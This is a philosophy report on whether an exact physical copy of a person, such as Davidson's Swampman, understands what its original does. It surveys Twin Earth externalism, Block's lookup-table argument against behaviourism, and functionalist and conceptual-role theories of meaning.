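# Would an exact copy of a mind understand what its original understands?

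## The copy and the question

Philosophers of mind use imaginary duplicates to ask how far a person's thoughts depend on the person's body. One such duplicate matches a living person particle for particle, but nobody made it and it has no past. Because its brain is the same, it moves and makes the same sounds as the person would. If a child asks it why the sky is blue, and the person knew, it gives the right explanation in the person's own words. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such a being understands the child's question, or even its own reply. Most who believe it understands think that understanding depends on how a thing is now, while most who disagree think it depends partly on where the thing came from.

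In this report, the original is the person whom a copy matches. An accidental copy is an exact match that arises by chance, with no causal link to the original. A scanned copy is one that a machine would produce by reading the original's structure and rebuilding it elsewhere. The two kinds of copy could be physically indistinguishable, but the accidental copy is the purer test of what a body can do without a history, because the original played no part in producing it.

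### Swampman and his forerunners

The best-known accidental copy is Swampman. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced it in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1986 lecture that he later reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes the tree. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It meets his friends, seems to recognise them and seems to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, Davidson's own subject, which concerns how one could work out what a speaker means without already knowing any of the language.

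Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them or anything else. It does not know their names, and it cannot remember the house. When it makes the sound "house", it does not mean what Davidson meant by the word, because it never learned the word in a setting that could give the sound that meaning, "or any meaning at all". Davidson cannot see how Swampman could mean anything by its sounds, or have any thoughts. He adds in a footnote that he does not claim a thing with an accidental or artificial origin could never think. In his view, Swampman would come to have thoughts and mean things by its words once it had interacted with the world for long enough.

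The example takes up less than a page of an essay about how people can know their own thoughts without looking for evidence, if things outside them partly settle what those thoughts are. Davidson credited Stephen Stich, who had used a very similar example nine years before the essay appeared in print. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, imagined a technology for building atom-for-atom replicas of people, and added that it would make no difference if the replication were entirely accidental. His purpose was nearly the opposite of Davidson's. He wanted to spell out a working assumption of scientific psychology, that a person and a replica are psychologically identical in every respect that helps to explain what they do. Suppose the original remembers seeing the Watergate hearings on television. A replica created long afterwards only seems to remember them,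 though it has the same memory trace and will talk about the hearings in the same way. Stich called remembering, knowing and seeing "hybrid" states because each appears to combine a purely psychological part, which the replica shares, with some further fact about the world or the past, which it may not share.

Ruth Millikan had also described an accidental copy before Davidson did. In *On Swampkinds*, she sets his passage beside one from her 1984 book, in which molecules in random motion form your exact double by cosmic accident. She wrote that the double would have no ideas, beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes. Davidson reached the same verdict because the copy lacks an individual's past, whereas Millikan's main reason was that it lacks a species' evolutionary past. An objection to one argument may therefore not affect the other.

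Millikan also lists what is normally in place when a man thinks about his wife. He comes from a long line of ancestors whose genes natural selection sifted. He grew up among the things he thinks about, and his wife is part of what made him able to think of her. His head is wired in a certain way. Millikan provisionally adds that he has dispositions that tie him to particular things in his surroundings, so that he tends to form beliefs about his wife when he sees her and seldom when he sees anyone else. The copy has all of the wiring, but it has no ancestors and did not grow up. Whether it has the ties to particular things is disputed, since it would react to the same woman in the same kitchen in the same way.

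The match is close enough for an observer to learn a lot about the original from the copy. Millikan notes that someone examining Swampman could infer that Davidson is tall, that he speaks French with an accent and English without one, and that people can induce him to play the piano. Nothing in the copy's body shows what it lacks. In *Duplicating Thoughts*, Kirk Ludwig (1996) imagines that he is such a copy. He would then have no wife, parents, siblings, colleagues or friends, and no training in philosophy. He would still have every belief-like state that normally goes with having them, just as a copy can have a scar without ever having had a wound.

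### What "understand" covers

Ludwig also noticed that Davidson makes two claims about Swampman that need separate treatment. The first is that Swampman recognises nobody, knows nobody's name and remembers nothing from before the lightning. Ludwig thinks this is uncontroversial, because recognising, knowing and remembering carry requirements about the past or about knowledge. The second is that Swampman means nothing and thinks nothing. Davidson moves from the first claim to the second without a break, so a reader can easily miss that they are different in kind. But someone can mean *house* by "house" without remembering where his house is, as people with failing memories do when they sincerely ask where they live.

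The word "understand" has the same trouble, only worse, since it covers at least four things that a copy might have or lack separately.

One kind of understanding is linguistic understanding, which is meaning something by one's own words and grasping what others mean by theirs. Davidson denies that Swampman has this kind when he says it means nothing by "house". A second kind is recognising and knowing, as when someone understands who is at the door. The copy immediately fails in many of these cases, because one cannot recognise what one has never come across. A third kind is know-how. At a piano, Swampman's fingers would do whatever Davidson's would have done, and the only doubt is whether to call this a skill in a creature that never practised.

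The fourth is explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something is so that one can apply to new cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), it differs from ordinary knowledge in that it seems to be about connections. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, but to understand why the coffee spilled, they have to connect the spill with something else, such as the knee that jostled the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this understanding-why from the understanding of a whole subject, such as politics. Epistemologists study both and mostly leave the understanding of languages and concepts to others. An accidental copy makes that division awkward. If asked about the coffee, the copy will say that a knee jostled the table and that a heavier table would have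 stayed put. From anyone else, this answer would be good evidence of a grasp of the connection, and nothing in it seems to require the copy to have a past. Yet if the copy's words and thoughts are about nothing, it is hard to see what it could be connecting.

So whether the copy understands what its original understands depends largely on whether the copy's states have content. The content of a thought or sentence is how it represents the world as being, and so what would make it true. Reference is a narrower notion, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about.

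### Twin Earth

Internalists and externalists disagree about whether two physically identical people could have thoughts with different content. Internalists say they couldn't, because what is inside a thinker fixes the content of their thoughts. Externalists say that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, such as nearby substances, other speakers or past events. (One set of facts *fixes* another if no two things can be alike in the first and differ in the second. Philosophers say that the second set "supervenes" on the first.) The thought experiment that made externalism popular is older than Swampman, and Davidson told the Swampman story partly because he thought his readers might be weary of the earlier one.

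Hilary Putnam presented it in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) to challenge a pair of assumptions. One is that knowing the meaning of a word is just being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't presuppose the existence of anything besides the person in it. The other is that the meaning of a word determines which things the word applies to. If both are true, two speakers in the same psychological state must apply their words to the same things.

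Suppose there is a distant planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth, where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in their rivers and taps tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and they call it "water", but it is not H2O. It has a long, complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. Oscar, an ordinary speaker on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ. Putnam says the two "understood" the term differently, although their scientists would have needed about another fifty years to find this out.

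Putnam uses the way people teach words like "water" to answer the objection that in 1750 the word applied to either liquid and chemistry later narrowed it. Someone points at a glass and says that this is water. The word then applies to that liquid and to anything that is the same liquid, and investigators have to discover which things are. An Englishman of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, though nobody could yet have corrected him.

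Putnam has another case, which needs no unknown chemistry. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because some people in his community can tell them apart. If he had a molecule-for-molecule double on a planet where the two words were switched, the double would mean beech when it said "elm". He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

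The elm case also avoids a flaw in the original story. Human bodies are largely water, so Oscar and his counterpart could not be exact duplicates. Stich advised anyone bothered by this to choose a material that people do not generally have inside them. The point doesn't need a second planet either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives the example of "chicory" and "endive", which British and American speakers use the opposite way round. A Londoner and a New Yorker who know nothing about salad could be alike inside in every relevant respect and still refer to different leaves with the same word.

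Putnam's argument was about words, and he thought it absurd that his double's psychological state might differ at all from his own. Others extended the argument to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* sets out the reasoning. We report beliefs with sentences, such as "Oscar believes that water is wet." If "water is wet" means different things when Oscar and his counterpart say it, and each sentence expresses what its speaker believes, then the two believe different things. Some philosophers reject this reasoning entirely. Others accept it for one kind of content but keep a second kind, "narrow" content, which duplicates always share. On one version, the narrow content of "water" is something like a rule that takes a speaker's surroundings and yields what the word refers to there. Oscar and his counterpart follow the same rule, but the word refers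 to different things because their surroundings differ.

Oscar's counterpart on Twin Earth has lived a full life among lakes of XYZ, so his word "water" has something to refer to. Swampman has no past, an important difference between the two cases that is easy to overlook. Someone can accept Putnam's argument that duplicates may understand a word differently and still find it incredible that a duplicate would understand nothing.

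### Ludwig's four questions

Ludwig keeps these issues apart by asking four questions about an accidental copy of himself:

1. Would it have the same thoughts as he does?
2. Would it speak his language?
3. Would it have any thoughts?
4. Would it speak any language?

He uses "thought" to mean any mental state with content, such as a belief, a desire or a perceptual experience. Two people have the same thought if they have the same kind of state with the same content. He excludes knowing, seeing and remembering from the comparison so that the copy's failure to remember anything does not settle the question in advance.

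The answer to his first question is no on any theory, because of the word "I". Suppose the original moves to the next room and the copy sits down in his chair. The original thinks "I am married", and his thought is about himself and is true. The copy, if it has thoughts, has one it would put in the same words, but that thought is about the copy and is false. Stich had made the same point with wine. He believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. A new replica of him would say the same, but it would be wrong, because it has never tasted anything. Stich argued that if one belief is true and the other false, they cannot be the same belief. He admitted in an appendix that ordinary talk is looser. When two candidates each believe that he himself will win the election, we can say that they have the same belief or different ones, and neither sounds odd. But the beliefs differ in content,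 because content has to do with truth. The copy may still understand "I". If it means anything by the word, it follows the same rule as everybody else, that "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

Ludwig's second question is nearly as quick to answer. He keeps track of many people by descriptions such as "the man I met last Friday in my office". The copy met nobody last Friday, so its description picks out no one, and a name that depends on that description may refer to no one either. If the meaning of a name is the person it names, as many philosophers believe, then the copy speaks at best a slightly different language from the original.

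Theories do disagree on the remaining questions, whether the copy has any thoughts and whether it has any language. Someone who thinks content requires past causal contact with things will answer no to all four questions. Someone who thinks content depends partly on how the surrounding community uses words may well grant the copy thoughts and a language, though perhaps a poorer language than the original's. If present dispositions and surroundings determine content, the copy presumably has thoughts, and which thoughts it has depends on where it is.

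Ludwig defines internalism as simply the denial of externalism, so it does not settle whether the copy thinks. It denies that relations to outside things determine the content of thoughts, but does not add that a thinker's internal physical state determines it. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could therefore accept internalism and still deny that the copy has any thoughts. The conclusion that the copy has all the original's thoughts, apart from those about "I", follows only if we also assume that internal physical state determines content. Ludwig left open both whether that assumption is true and whether the copy thinks. He thought philosophy could show that the copy might have thoughts, but that whether it would have them is an empirical matter.

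### Three claims about what fixes understanding

The dispute over the copy bears on three general claims, each more cautious than the one before.

- **Behaviour fixes understanding.** Two things that would make the same movements and sounds in all the same circumstances understand the same things.
- **Inner organisation fixes understanding.** Two things understand the same things if their inner states have the same causes and effects and interact with one another in the same way.
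- **Complete physical form fixes understanding.** Two things that match particle for particle understand the same things.

Each claim is more cautious than the last because it requires a stricter likeness. Things that match particle for particle have the same inner organisation. Things with the same inner organisation behave alike, since that organisation includes every route from sensory input to bodily action. If behaviour fixes understanding, then things with the same inner organisation must also understand alike, so inner organisation fixes understanding too. By the same reasoning, if inner organisation fixes understanding, so does physical form.

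These implications do not hold in reverse. A machine might give all of a person's replies through a quite different internal process. Someone who denied that the machine understood those replies would have to give up the claim about behaviour but could keep the other two. Similarly, a silicon device might have a person's inner organisation, state for state. Someone who thought that understanding needs living tissue could deny that the device understands and still hold that physical form determines understanding.

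If Davidson is right, Swampman is a counterexample to all three claims. It shares Davidson's physical form, and therefore his organisation and behaviour, but does not understand what he understands. This works only if we describe behaviour as mere movements and sounds. If greeting an old friend counts as behaviour, Swampman does not behave as Davidson did, because it has no old friends to greet. But a defender of the behaviour claim who gave this reply would be including the history Swampman lacks in the description of behaviour.

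Read strictly, all three claims are false even without the Swampman case. Two duplicates who say "I" think about different people, and if Putnam is right, two duplicates who say "water" may think about different liquids. Ludwig's questions help to sort out this complication. A defender of physical form can fall back on the weaker claim that physical form fixes whether a thing understands anything at all, even if its surroundings help to settle exactly what it understands. The claims about organisation and behaviour have weaker versions too, and the logical order among the three stays the same. Twin Earth does not refute the weaker versions, since Oscar and his counterpart both understand plenty, but Davidson's verdict on Swampman, if it is true, does.

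If the verdict is false and Swampman understands everything the original did, that would only remove one objection to the claim about physical form. It would do very little to support the claim about behaviour, because Swampman has the right internal structure as well as the right replies. Testing the claim about behaviour separately requires a being that gives the right replies without having that structure.

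## Whether behaviour alone fixes understanding

The claim that behaviour fixes understanding comes from behaviourism, the view that understanding something just is being disposed to act and answer in the right ways. For a behaviourist, understanding long division consists entirely of dispositions such as getting the right answer to a sum and noticing a mistake in a friend's working. Something can have a disposition without having a past. For example, a pane of glass that came into existence a second ago would be as brittle as any other. On this view, an accidental copy therefore understands whatever its original did.

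### Ryle and Turing

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle discussed understanding in the chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949) on knowing how to do things. He argued against the idea that a performance is intelligent because hidden mental events cause it. When we call someone's performance intelligent, he thought, we are describing their "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not its causes. Similarly, to call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name something inside it that makes it break. According to *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, Ryle also rejected the ideas that we understand other people by applying a theory or by simulating their thinking.

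Ryle can accept that one good performance isn't enough for understanding, since a beginner can win a game by luck. He can also accept that something in the brain makes good performances possible, but he denies that this is what we mean when we say that somebody understands.

The mathematician Alan Turing claimed less than Ryle did. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing declined to define "think" and proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about this test. He also allowed that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and fail, so he did not make passing a requirement for thinking. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing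 Test* (2013), quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing said that his question was not the same as "Do machines think" but seemed "near enough for our present purposes". These statements do not commit Turing to the view that thinking or understanding consists in giving good replies.

A later view related to behaviourism does concern what having a mind consists in. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that we can predict what many things will do by treating them as rational agents and working out what they ought to believe and want. He says that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Swampman would qualify at once, because the predictions that worked for Davidson's movements and sounds would also work for Swampman's.

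### Block's machine

By the 1970s most philosophers thought they had refuted behaviourism. A desire for ice cream makes a person reach for a cone only if they believe it is ice cream, so we cannot match each desire with its own disposition to behave. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it. Someone who is paralysed can also be in pain without being able to act on it.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block agreed that the cases of hidden pain and paralysis show that a mind can exist without the usual behaviour. But he noticed that they do not refute the behaviourist claim that the right behaviour is *enough* for having a mind. Refuting that claim requires a case of the behaviour without the mind. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is much harder to see how anyone could pretend perfectly, whatever the question, to be able to think,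 because anything that good at pretending would seem to have that ability.

Block made the view he was attacking as strong as he could. Turing's test relied on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father", was convincing enough that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. So Block dropped the judge and assumed for the sake of argument that we can say what makes a reply sensible. He also replaced dispositions with capacities, so that a paralysed or sulking person would still count as intelligent. The resulting view is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

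His counterexample works like this:

1. Take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Because there are only finitely many words, and only so many fit into an hour, the number of strings is finite.
2. Keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second party always replies sensibly. A very large team of programmers could in principle list them. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
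3. Record the list in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one and types out its second sentence, B.
4. When the person types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out the fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block's imagined machine would reply sensibly to anything a person might type, so it has the capacity that behaviourists equate with intelligence. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

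The claim that behaviour fixes understanding is about pairs of things that behave alike, but the machine as described so far does not match any particular person. Block therefore lets the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. McDermott adds that they would also have to store the timing of each keystroke. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that took equally long over both could be told apart from her.

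Block's argument carries over easily to understanding. He points out that a person could memorise suitable replies in Chinese while understanding only English. We wouldn't say that this person understood Chinese, however well the conversation went. John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for handling symbols, raises a further issue about inner organisation. The machine has no explanatory understanding either. Asked about the spilled coffee, it could give the same replies as an accidental copy, about the knee and about the heavier table, but it would have done nothing to make them fit together. If a programmer changed one stored reply, the others would stay the same, whereas a person who stopped believing that the knee had hit the table would also answer many other questions differently.

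### The size of the table

Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word in a string, so there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole string, the list would need the atoms of 10^320 such universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out reduces the number enough only for very short conversations. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10^15 of them make sense. Five such sentences, or 100 words, give 10^75 strings, which would just fit in the observable universe at one string per atom. A sixth sentence raises the number to 10^90, too many to fit. An hour's conversation might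 take 100 sentences, or 10^1500 strings.

Block also describes a version that stores the replies as a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. Since only the questioner's half of the conversation then branches, the exponent falls by about half, to 750. But these figures assume that the questioner makes only sensible remarks, when a questioner could type anything. McDermott allows the questioner up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words with a few invented ones, and calculates more than 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty turns, the tree grows to more than 10^17,000 branching points.

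Block replies that it doesn't matter whether such a machine could actually exist. Behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. He adds that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes could fit inside something the size of a head. The physics there might differ from ours without any difference in human psychology.

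This seems right as a reply to Ryle, but it does not refute Turing. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, point out that Turing never claimed more than that a machine which does well in his game would in fact be thinking. A machine that cannot exist is not a counterexample to that claim. A behaviourist might fall back on the same position and say that, given the actual laws of nature, nothing behaves like a person without understanding like one. Block replies that if the two always go together, there is presumably a reason, perhaps that nothing small enough to exist can talk sensibly without a certain kind of inner structure. In that case, the structure is a better candidate for what intelligence is than the talk is.

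Dennett, by contrast, complained that philosophers had used Turing's test as a pretext for endless arguments about imaginary counterexamples. But anyone willing to learn from Swampman can hardly object that Block's machine is far-fetched. Swampman does have one advantage: its appearance would be extremely improbable, but unlike Block's machine, it would not need more storage than the universe has.

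### A limit on storage

Dennett proposed to Block an amended definition that would exclude the machine. It defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *without* an exponential explosion, meaning without a search or a store that multiplies with every further step of the conversation. The amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, which Block points out concedes his conclusion. He also doubts that it would exclude enough. He imagines a computer that tracks every elementary particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. This computer would need no giant table, and Block suggested that it would not be intelligent either. That is much less obvious than it is for the table, and he later told the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that the passage went too far.

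Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, makes better use of the limit. He accepts that Block is right in principle, and asks whether a conversation could reveal that a machine is not a table. His method is to sample conversations at random. Suppose that the machine replies sensibly to three quarters of them. With 100 conversations, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible ones is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27.

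A machine that can handle half of all possible conversations from memory needs storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold at most 10^200 bits, which he thinks is far too generous. He assumes each English word carries only five bits of information, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices instead of 10,000, because English is so predictable. Even so, a table the size of the universe could cover only about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words. In his calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowers the limit to about 37 seconds, and then to about 27 after allowing for the time signals take to cross so large a machine.

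So the table is no reason to doubt that something which talks sensibly for an hour understands what it says, though there might be other reasons, which Shieber doesn't rule out. His result supports treating good conversation as evidence that the right sort of process is going on inside. It doesn't support the view that understanding is nothing more than good conversation, and if anything it counts against that view, because the test is worth running only if what is inside matters.

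### More than conversation

Another complaint is that typing is a small part of what people do. Someone who understands the word "house" can also find a house, walk into it and notice that the roof leaks. Block's machine can do none of these things, so perhaps it lacks most of the relevant dispositions.

Block answers by describing a table that controls a body. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of possible sequences in a given time is finite too. If the Martians were otherwise like us, nobody would treat their eyes as a reason to deny that they were intelligent. But programmers could list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a Martian, though it would only look things up. David Braddon-Mitchell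 and Frank Jackson describe a similar table for the whole life of a human being. Adding dispositions makes the table vastly bigger but doesn't change how it works.

A table eventually runs out, but people also stop talking eventually, because they die, and few could pass a test that lasted 90 years. One could argue that people still seem able to talk indefinitely, since they would go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But Block notes that this is a claim about how their minds work, which a behaviourist is not entitled to use.

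### Who did the understanding?

The remaining reply is that the machine's answers do come from understanding, but the understanding is the programmers'. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. Block agrees, and compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. But this doesn't help a behaviourist, who has to credit understanding to whatever has the capacity to reply. Here that is the machine, because the programmers never hear the questions.

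McDermott thinks that a table written by people should not be allowed to take Turing's test, because the judge is in effect talking to those people after a delay. He suggests filling the table another way, starting with a program that models Aunt Bertha's psychology. He assumes, as much of cognitive science does, that such a program is possible and would have her beliefs and intentions. Compilers, which prepare software to run, often "unroll" a loop by replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle unroll the whole model into Block's table, which contains only rules of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". No stage of the unrolling changes what the program would say, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would lose its mental states. He concludes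 that we cannot dismiss the table as mindless out of hand.

This is the most serious challenge to Block, but it isn't convincing. Many small steps can add up to a large difference even if no single step seems to matter, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The later steps also involve more than they seem to. To replace part of the model with a bare reply, the compiler has to work out what the model would reply in every possible conversation. That looks very much like running the model through all of them in advance. If the model understood anything, it presumably did so then, and the finished table only stores the results.

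In a footnote, Block considers a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, with neither authors nor a model behind it. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent as the others because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. Of all the lookup machines, this one is the most like Swampman. Suppose that it happens to contain Davidson's replies, and that someone asks it, Davidson and Swampman why the coffee spilled. All three give the same answer, but Swampman's brain reaches it through the same steps as Davidson's, while the table only finds the right entry. Block's reason for denying that the table understands therefore does not apply to Swampman. Anyone who thinks that Swampman understands nothing needs a reason other than how it produces its answers.

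## Whether inner organisation fixes understanding

Functionalism keeps a good deal of behaviourism but is compatible with Block's objection to the lookup table. Functionalists agree with Block that it matters how a reply comes about, but they think only the organisation of the process matters. They define a mental state by its role in a creature, which consists of what tends to cause the state, what behaviour it tends to cause, and how it interacts with the creature's other states. Block's table has almost nothing inside it that could play such roles, while an accidental copy of a mind has as much as its original.

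Functionalists also avoid the trouble that behaviourists had with desires, because their definitions of a mental state can mention other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that these definitions leave open what the states consist of. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays the role of pain in humans, a human with that activity is in pain, but a Martian or an android could be in pain through something quite different.

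### Defining pain without mentioning pain

Definitions that explain each mental state partly in terms of others look circular. The American philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle with a technique of Frank Ramsey's. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) compares psychology to a detective's speech about a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The audience has never heard of X, Y or Z before, but the speech explains who they are supposed to be. If the audience then learns that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and no other three people, fit this account, it has to conclude that they are X, Y and Z.

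For Lewis, the counterpart of the speech is everything that everybody knows about how mental states arise and what they lead to. A toy version with two states, pain and worry, is enough to show the method:

1. Join the claims into one sentence: injury tends to cause pain, pain tends to cause wincing and worry, and worry tends to cause pacing up and down.
2. Replace the names of the mental states with variables: injury tends to cause x, x tends to cause wincing and y, and y tends to cause pacing up and down. Call this T(x, y).
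3. Add that some pair of states fits the description: ∃x ∃y T(x, y). This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it contains no mental words.
4. Define both states at once. Someone is in pain if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and they are in x]. They are worried if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and they are in y].

The definitions are no longer circular, because the definition of pain doesn't use the word "worry" and the definition of worry doesn't use the word "pain". Lewis also required that only one pair of states fit the theory. If Green, White and Scarlet had done everything that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did, he thought, "X" would name nobody. The toy theory would fail this test, since a state of alarm might fit it as well as pain does. A serious version would need far more claims. Lewis required only that most of them be true, so a few mistakes in common sense would not imply that pain doesn't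 exist.

Beliefs need one more step because they have content. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis derives that content from the assumption that people are roughly rational. A person's whole system of beliefs and desires is an inner state that tends to cause certain behaviour, and its content is whatever would best make sense of that behaviour. Dennett applies a similar test to the whole person, so good predictions are enough for him to attribute beliefs. But Lewis applies it to an inner state that causes the behaviour, and Block's table has no such state.

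### The copy's first moment

An accidental copy meets definitions of this kind as soon as it exists. What a brain state would cause, and what would cause it, depend on the state's physical character, the rest of the body and the laws of nature, all of which are the same for the copy and the original. If some state of the original's brain plays the role of believing that heavy tables are hard to jostle, the matching state of the copy's brain plays it too.

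The copy's belief can fit the definitions even though lightning produced it and no table was involved. The definitions concern what *tends* to cause a state, and a state can keep its usual tendencies when it arises in an unusual way. A surgeon who set off the right nerve activity with an electrode would cause real pain, even without an injury.

The argument does depend on narrow roles, which we can describe without mentioning anything outside the body. Behaviour is hard to describe this way because we usually describe it by what it achieves. Lewis's example is kicking a ball to a team-mate, which requires a ball and a team. He could have described only the angle of the knee and the speed of the foot, but then the definitions would not fit aliens with differently shaped bodies. He instead uses a conditional, saying that the player's body moved in such a way that, if it were on a flat surface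 in normal gravity, with a ball in front of it and a team-mate some distance away, the foot would have sent the ball within the team-mate's reach. We can describe Swampman's "greeting" of Davidson's friends in a similar way, without requiring Swampman to have any friends.

Lewis thought there must be a good sense in which Swampman is the original's "mental twin" and believes what the original does. Swampman has not had time to become acquainted with anything, so it has no beliefs whose content depends on acquaintance. But some beliefs seem to stay the same when a thinker's surroundings change, such as the belief that square pegs don't fit round holes. Another is the belief that there is a famous seaside place called "Blackpool", even if the thinker has some other Blackpool in mind.

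Lewis also said that Swampman shares the belief that the stuff it has heard of under the name "water" falls from clouds. But Swampman has not heard of anything, so by Lewis's own account of when the belief is true, Swampman's is false, though it is still a belief. This means a copy could have all the original's narrow beliefs and be wrong about many things that the original was right about.

Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that the similarity between original and copy must be one of belief. They suggest that the two may share only a disposition, meaning that the copy's states would have the same content as the original's if it had the original's surroundings and history. This would explain why the two behave alike without crediting the copy with any beliefs. The reply is fair for water but less satisfying for pegs, because it is hard to see what a history would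 add to the copy's ability to work out that the corners will catch.

### "And", "prime" and "water"

Conceptual role semantics applies the functionalist idea directly to meaning. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes it as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision-making. That role includes what a thought *would* have led to if other things had been different. This matters for a copy that is one second old, because it has not yet inferred anything. Not every effect of a thought counts towards its meaning. Happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, but Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, points out that this effect is not part of what they mean.

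The word "and" is the easiest case. According to *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a mental symbol means *and* if a thinker uses it in these ways:

- Someone who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept "P and Q".
- Someone who accepts "P and Q" goes on to accept P, and also to accept Q.

A symbol for "or" would have a different role from a symbol for "and", since P follows from "P and Q" but not from "P or Q". The copy makes the same inferences as the original, so if these inferences give the original's words their meaning, they give the copy's words the same meaning.

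"Prime" has a more complicated role of the same general kind. A person who understands it will infer from "this number is prime" that "only 1 and the number itself divide it", and will make the reverse inference for whole numbers above 1. If asked whether 91 is prime, they may divide it by 7, get 13 and say no. The copy would do the same calculation. Both would make mistakes with very large numbers, so a theory of meaning has to say which of their dispositions count as mistakes. This is difficult, but any answer that works for the original should also work for the copy, unless it depends on how the original was taught.

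The role "water" plays in a person's inferences doesn't fix what it refers to. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth make all the same inferences with the word but refer to different liquids. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, distinguishes words like "water", whose reference can differ between such twins, from words like "zero", whose reference can't. He sets aside speakers who defer to others about what a word means. This exception matters for copies because someone who half remembers "prime" from school, and relies on mathematicians for the rest, is in much the same position as Putnam with his elms, and so is their copy.

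Names show most clearly what the copy lacks. Lewis splits a belief about a particular thing into two parts. When someone believes that Anna is tall, they take themselves to know a tall woman in a certain way, and Anna is the woman they in fact know in that way. The copy has the first part, since it takes itself to know a tall woman called Anna. But it has never met or heard of her, so it lacks the second part and has no belief about Anna until something connects it with her.

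The rules for "and" specify how to reason with P and Q, but not what P and Q mean. If Davidson is right that none of the copy's sentences means anything, its "and" only joins one meaningless sound to another, however regularly. So the inferential role of "and" supports only the conclusion that if the copy means anything by its sentences, it means *and* by "and". Arithmetic may be an exception to Davidson's claim, because the meaning of "7 is prime and 9 is not" seems to depend little on contact with objects. Anyone who denies that the copy understands this sentence has to explain what contact with objects would add.

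### How far a role extends

Conceptual role semanticists disagree about whether conceptual roles extend beyond the thinker's body. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) seeks a theory of meaning for cognitive science and treats the roles as narrow, or confined to the thinker. Reference is a second factor, which relates the thinker's inner states to the world. On this two-factor theory, the copy has all of the first factor from the start, and the only question is how much of the second it has.

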